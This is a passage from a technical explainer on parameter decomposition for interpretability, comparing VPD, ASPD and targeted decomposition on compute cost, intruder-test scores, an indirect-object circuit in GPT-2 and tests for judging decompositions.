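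Researchers have since decomposed parts of larger transformers, and the results suggest the announcement was too optimistic. The compute needed for a single run on a large model would probably be manageable. Finding settings that work would be harder, as would telling whether the result is right when nobody knows the model's mechanisms.

### Compute and memory

A later experiment allows a rough estimate of how much compute VPD used. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) decomposed only the parts of the same four-layer model that process CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. The paper reports that this took about 7 per cent of the arithmetic operations that the full decomposition did. Based on the paper's settings and its rule for counting operations, the CSS run took very roughly $7 \times 10^{18}$ operations, assuming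 three adversary steps per batch, as in VPD. The full run would then have taken about $10^{20}$ operations, or about three days on one chip that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second.

Scaling this figure up requires more assumptions. If the number of subcomponents per matrix grows with the model's width, and the importance predictor grows in proportion to the model, then the compute per token is proportional to the number of decomposed weights, which is about 250 times larger in Qwen-3-8B. Decomposing a larger model might also require more text.

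| Run | Operations | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|
| Four-layer model | $10^{20}$ | 3 days |
| Qwen-3-8B, same amount of text | $2.5 \times 10^{22}$ | 2 years |
| Qwen-3-8B, 250 times as much text | $6 \times 10^{24}$ | 500 years |

A large company could afford even the last of these, which would take a thousand chips six months. But researchers usually need many runs to find good settings, and the company could not easily afford dozens of runs this size.

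Memory may be a tighter limit. The transformer that predicts importances in VPD has about 540 million weights, 19 times as many as the matrices being decomposed. At the same ratio, Qwen-3-8B would need a predictor with about 130 billion weights. A smaller one might be enough, because the predictor in the CSS run had only about 50 million. But Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that accurate predictions require a more sophisticated network than theirs, so a smaller predictor could make the decomposition worse.

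A better starting point might also shorten training. The blogger guydar proposes in *Brain Dump on Parameter Decompositions, Transcoders, etc* to start from noisy copies of the model's own weights instead of random numbers, but has not tested the idea. The proposal relies mainly on gated MLPs, where each neuron already resembles a simple part with its own switch, and its benefit for attention is less clear.

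### Settings and the learning signal

VPD is more stable than APD but still has many settings. The researcher has to choose five loss weights, the number of subcomponents in each matrix, the strength of the adversary, and how some of these change during training.

Training settings that work for one task may not suit another. When Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the same four-layer model on two sets of inputs, they turned the adversary on after 80 per cent of training for one set and after 20 per cent for the other. Cao and colleagues ran VPD on larger models and found that its sparsity penalty was often too weak or too strong, leaving subcomponents active on far too many or far too few tokens. They tried adjusting the penalty automatically, but VPD's results on these models stayed poor.

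Cao and colleagues think the learning signal is also a problem. VPD evaluates subcomponents mainly by their effect on the model's final output, so improving a subcomponent in an early layer requires tracing that effect back through every later layer. Cao and colleagues propose comparing each decomposed matrix's output directly with that of the original matrix.

### Many parts and many possible answers

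Even a perfect decomposition would leave a lot to interpret. VPD used about 10,000 subcomponents for four layers. If that number grows with both width and depth, Qwen-3-8B would need about 480,000. Researchers would also have to explain how the subcomponents work together. Bushnaq and colleagues traced a few predictions by hand, and say they will need automated methods to describe a whole model.

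A second run could then return a different set of parts. The same weights can be split in many ways, as in the identity matrix example, and VPD's subcomponents vary considerably between runs. Extra constraints can reduce the choice, but they help only if they favour the parts the network uses. Cao and colleagues constrain the choice by tying each part of the weights to a feature of the activations.

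### Activation-supported parameter decomposition

In September 2026, Cao and colleagues introduced Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD). Like VPD, it describes a weight matrix $W$ with rank-one components, each of which reads along a direction $v_c$ and writes along a direction $u_c$. ASPD differs from VPD in how it decides which components are on.

An encoder reads the residual stream $r$ at a token and produces a long list $s(r)$ in which only a few entries are above zero. This list is the shared sparse code. A decoder $d$ uses it to reconstruct the residual stream, as in a sparse autoencoder. The same list also switches the components on and off:

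$$\hat{y} = \sum_c g_c\,(v_c \cdot x)\,u_c, \qquad g_c = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s_c(r) > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the input to the matrix and $\hat{y}$ is the reconstruction of its output. Leaving out a small term that revives unused entries, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|Wx - \hat{y}\|^2 + \|r - d(s(r))\|^2$$

The first term provides the local learning signal, because it compares the outputs of a single matrix. The second term makes the code represent the activations, so that a component is on only when a particular feature is present. For example, if entry 5 of the code is active when a text mentions a television network, component 5 is on for the same tokens, and a researcher can start to interpret the component from that feature.

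Ideally, Cao and colleagues would measure how removing each component affects each feature, and train to keep the number of such effects small. With 24,576 components and as many features, that would mean measuring about 600 million pairs at every training step. Sharing one code between features and components is a substitute that takes less compute.

This formulation also covers transcoders. A transcoder feature with a ReLU contributes $(v_c \cdot x)\,u_c$ when $v_c \cdot x$ is positive and nothing otherwise, so it is a rank-one component that switches on and off. Cao and colleagues therefore trained a transcoder on a single weight matrix and treated it as a parameter decomposition. The transcoder uses the same direction to decide whether a component is on and to set its strength. ASPD learns these separately, so a component can be on even when $v_c \cdot x$ is negative.

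A transcoder is a parameter decomposition only in a loose sense. Neither the recast transcoder nor ASPD requires its components to sum to the original weights. Both reproduce what the matrix does to typical inputs, so their components may not be pieces of the matrix.

### Tests on three language models

Cao and colleagues decomposed one matrix in each of three models: an MLP input matrix in the first layer of GPT-2 small, an MLP output matrix about halfway through Gemma-2-2B, and an attention output matrix about halfway through Qwen-3-8B. They trained each decomposition on 2 billion tokens and aimed for an average of 32 active components per token.

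They measured interpretability with an intruder test, the odd-one-out task that Bushnaq and colleagues had used. Guessing among the five texts would succeed 20 per cent of the time.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Recast transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD with the local loss | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

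ASPD did well on all three models, while VPD was at or near chance on the two larger ones. On Qwen-3-8B, the difference between ASPD and the recast transcoder was within the margin of error, so tying components to a reconstruction of the residual stream made no clear difference, though it seems to have helped a lot on Gemma-2-2B.

The last row only weakly supports the argument about the learning signal. If distance from the output were VPD's main problem, the local loss should have largely solved it. VPD also did much better on the GPT-2 matrix than on the Gemma matrix, although the two have almost the same number of layers after them (11 and 12). VPD may also do worse on Gemma because a single matrix matters less in a larger model. The layers of Gemma-2-2B contain 182 weight matrices, and if a poor copy of one of them barely changes the output, VPD has little to learn from.

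The scores also depend on what counts as active. When Cao and colleagues ignored importances below 0.1, as Bushnaq and colleagues had done, VPD's score on GPT-2 rose to 0.53, about the same as the recast transcoder's. With the same cutoff and the local loss, VPD scored 0.38 on Gemma-2-2B, higher than the transcoder.

They also tested whether removing components changes only what a researcher wants to change. For this they trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the output of each matrix and chose a feature from it. They removed the components with the largest estimated effect on the feature, and measured what share of the total change in all features fell on the chosen one. On Qwen-3-8B the results were:

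| Method | Share of the change on the chosen feature | Ratio to removing random components |
|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 5.3% | 6.7 |
| Recast transcoder | 5.0% | 2.5 |
| VPD | 2.0% | 0.9 |

When Cao and colleagues targeted sets of features, up to 50 at once, the ratios were 11.1, 2.0 and 0.8. With both ASPD and the transcoder, about 95 per cent of the change fell on features other than the chosen one. ASPD's ratios look much better mainly because removing random ASPD components put a smaller share of the change on that feature.

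The test also measured side effects only at tokens where a chosen feature was active. ASPD switches a component off for most tokens, but the edit subtracts it from the weights for every token. An edit could therefore disrupt the model's output at other tokens without affecting the score.

### How fair is the comparison with VPD?

These results are the best available evidence that VPD does not yet work well on large models, but they are far from conclusive. Cao and colleagues ran VPD themselves as a competitor to their own method, and used the same loss weights for all three models, although each may need different settings. They also applied VPD to one matrix at a time, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all 24 matrices of their model together. Someone with more experience of VPD might get better results.

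The comparison also leaves out what VPD does best. The measures Bushnaq and colleagues consider most important are how many subcomponents the network needs on an input and how well its output survives adversarial ablation. Cao and colleagues did not report adversarial robustness for any method, and ASPD does not train for it. ASPD drops both the ablation losses and the loss that makes components sum to the weights, so its training does not enforce mechanistic or parameter faithfulness.

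Cao and colleagues tested these losses before leaving them out. Adding a random ablation loss to the recast transcoder lowered its interpretability score on Qwen-3-8B from 0.60 to 0.22, and requiring the components to sum to the weights lowered it to 0.36. They did not manage to add an adversary without substantially changing the transcoder. But removing the ablation losses from VPD with the local loss cut the share of change that fell on the chosen feature from 2.1 to 0.1 per cent. Cao and colleagues still think ablation losses are useful, partly because they discourage feature splitting, and leave combining them with ASPD to future work.

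ASPD reached larger models partly by dropping requirements that make parameter decomposition difficult. Its experiment on Qwen-3-8B covered only one matrix, with about 0.2 per cent of the model's weights, so it is misleading to say that ASPD scales to Qwen-3-8B without mentioning this limit.

### A decomposition of all of GPT-2 small

Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 weight matrices in the layers of GPT-2 small together, with 6,144 components for each matrix. The 442,368 components contain about a billion numbers, 12 times as many as the original matrices contain. At each token, about 32 components are active in each matrix, or roughly 2,300 across all 72.

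They used this decomposition to study how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A 2022 study had already identified the attention heads involved. One head in layer 3 and another in layer 5 detect that "John" has appeared before. A head in layer 8 uses this information to attend to the second "John", which leads later heads to avoid that name and attend to "Mary".

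ASPD divided these heads into smaller steps. In the layer-5 head, the main query component was active on names and the main key component on tokens that follow names. Removing both components eliminated the head's attention from the second "John" to the token after the first "John". In the layer-8 head, some value components responded more strongly to repeated names and took input from both earlier heads. Removing one query component and one key component from this head strongly reduced its attention to the second "John".

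The interventions are fairly good evidence for the individual steps. But Cao and colleagues used the known circuit to decide where to look, so the experiment shows that ASPD can add detail to an existing explanation, not that it would have found the circuit. Some detail is also missing, because they found no component for "Mary". Instead, a component for female words raises the scores of women's names and lowers those of men's, which could not explain how the model would choose between Mary and Anna. They also found many components for tokens that follow a name, but only a few seemed to matter. They suggest that feature splitting might be the reason.

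### The residual stream as an assumption

ASPD reads the residual stream, which brings an architectural assumption back into parameter decomposition. Cao and colleagues report that reading a matrix's own input instead can make the components less varied and harder to interpret. This happened mainly with matrices inside a layer, such as an MLP's output matrix, where most components were active on only a few unrelated tokens. They suspect that activations inside a layer contain too little information compared with the residual stream.

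Even in a transformer, the researcher has to choose where to read the residual stream. ASPD reads it before the attention layer for queries, keys and values. For the attention output matrix, ASPD reads it after the layer, because before the layer it doesn't yet contain what the heads bring from other tokens. But by then the stream already includes the output that the components have to reproduce.

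The decomposition of GPT-2 small builds in more of the architecture. The query, key and value matrices of a layer share one code, and the attention output matrix and both MLP matrices share another. Sharing codes saves computation, but it forces components with the same index to be active on the same tokens. For example, component 14 of a query matrix is always active when component 14 of the corresponding key matrix is, whether or not the model uses them together.

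A plain convolutional network has no residual stream, and in Mamba a code based only on the current token's residual stream may not show whether an old part of the recurrent state still matters. A researcher could choose other activations for each architecture, but Cao and colleagues' experience with activations inside transformer layers suggests that this choice can strongly affect the result.

### Decomposing only what some inputs use

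Another way to reduce the computation is to decompose only the parts that a model uses on chosen inputs, called the target data. Vigouroux and Sharkey do this with targeted parameter decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues had suggested this kind of approach as future work.

Training VPD on the target data alone would not be enough. Suppose a layer copies two numbers, so its weight matrix is the identity, and the second number is zero in all the target data. The component

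$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 7\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

turns $(1, 0)$ into $(1, 0)$, which is correct, and the target data provide no evidence against the 7. But if a researcher removed this component from the weights, the layer would turn $(0, 1)$ into $(-7, 1)$.

Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore train on two sets of text at once. On the target data, the subcomponents must reproduce the output while an adversary switches off the remainder, which is the part of the weights that the subcomponents leave out. On ordinary text, the remainder stays fully on, but training still randomly weakens the subcomponents and penalizes their importance. This pushes the 7 towards zero, because a subcomponent that interferes with ordinary text would have to count as important there. It also moves mechanisms that aren't used on the target data into the remainder.

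In the toy network with 100 functions, the method recovered the parts for three chosen inputs in about 500 training steps, compared with 2,500 for a full decomposition. On the four-layer language model, the CSS decomposition used 1,638 subcomponents, compared with 9,972 in the full one. A model made only of these 1,638 subcomponents stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6, but the divergence was 2 or more on every other language tested. When given English, it tended to predict "the" repeatedly.

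Some parts were surprisingly specific. One was active on indentation in CSS but not in Python, and another seemed to help predict units such as "px" after a number. Removing such parts made predictions worse on CSS but left predictions on other languages almost unchanged.

The largest model Vigouroux and Sharkey tried has 12 layers and 85 million weights outside the embedding, about the same as GPT-2 small. They decomposed it for just two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers almost always complete with "np" and "pd". Removing the parts specific to one line erased that line's completion, and the KL divergence on other text stayed below 0.01.

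Vigouroux and Sharkey then swapped the write directions of two pairs of parts, so that the model completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np". It did so in ordinary code too, and still predicted "np" and "pd" correctly in unrelated contexts. This is stronger evidence than the removals, because training never rewarded the parts for working when swapped. They tried only these two pairs, so they did not select the best of many attempts. However, they acknowledge that short memorized phrases are easier to edit than general knowledge.

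The targeted method saves compute only on narrow questions. If every topic took 7 per cent of the compute of a full decomposition, 15 separate topics would take more than decomposing the whole model once. The parts from separate runs also might not fit together. For the two Python lines in the four-layer model, the targeted method found 77 subcomponents, while the full decomposition uses at least 1,708 on the same text. Vigouroux and Sharkey say much of this difference arises because parts that always act together in the target data can merge into one. A researcher who adds more examples to the target data may therefore get different parts for the same line of code.

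### Judging a decomposition without known mechanisms

For large models, researchers have to rely on indirect tests, and a wrong decomposition can pass any one of them.

If a method finds real mechanisms, running it again from a different random start should give similar parts. In the targeted decomposition of the two Python lines, the read directions agreed closely between two runs, but the write directions of queries and keys agreed less well. This may be because a query part and a key part can rotate together without changing the attention score.

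Two runs can disagree and both be correct. The two splits of the $2 \times 2$ identity from the first section are equally correct, but every piece of one has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with every piece of the other. For a mechanism with a rank above one, researchers would have to compare the sums of the pieces. Agreement can also be misleading, since SVD gives essentially the same answer every time and still misses the five mechanisms of the pentagon network.

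Passing an adversarial ablation test is weak evidence that a decomposition is useful, since a "decomposition" whose only part is the whole network would pass perfectly. It is also unclear how strong the adversary should be. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring enough robustness for the ablations and edits that researchers expect to perform. This is sensible for a specific project but makes methods harder to compare.

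Ablation can also miss backup mechanisms. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a small model to copy a number, randomly switching off one of two attention layers so that each learned to do the task alone. Their method then left many of the relevant parts in the remainder, because either layer was enough to produce the right output. Someone trying to erase a fact from a language model could leave a working copy behind in the same way.

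One proposed partial check for missing backups is to remove a part first from the full model and then from a version that contains only the active parts. If the removal does much more damage to the reduced version, the full model probably has a backup that the reduced version lacks. The check works for only a small fraction of parts. It gave preliminary signs of missing backups in the CSS decomposition and no such signs in the 12-layer Python decomposition.

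**Predicted edits.** Goodfire, the company that developed VPD, argues that if subcomponents isolate a model's true mechanisms, researchers should be able to make clean, targeted changes to the model by editing them. This test is most convincing when researchers state in advance what an edit will do and measure its effects on all kinds of text, as Vigouroux and Sharkey largely did with their swap. But the test covers only the parts researchers choose to edit, which are often the easiest to understand. Fine-tuning can change a model precisely without explaining how it works, so a successful edit alone is fairly weak evidence that the subcomponents are the model's true mechanisms.

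Interpretability scores from intruder tests measure whether the texts that activate a part look alike to a language model, but not what the part computes. This matters especially for ASPD, because its code determines when a component is on and is trained much like a sparse autoencoder. The code could therefore produce a high score even if the component's weights were wrong.

Cao and colleagues partly address this by asking a language model whether each component has the same meaning as the output feature it affects most. The model gives 3 points for similar meanings, 2 if it is unsure and 1 for different ones. On Qwen-3-8B, ASPD scored 0.61 points above random pairs, the recast transcoder 0.64 and VPD 0.17. ASPD's score shows some connection between when a component is on and what it writes, but doesn't show that the original matrix contains the component. A faithful component could also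 score badly if it performs a step that people have no simple word for.

Researchers can also build harder test cases in which they know more of the correct answer. Vigouroux and Sharkey's copying model, for example, tests for one specific failure, and weight-sparse transformers could serve as larger tests because people can partly understand their circuits. These models may be easier to decompose than ordinary ones, so researchers would learn more from a failure on them than from a success.
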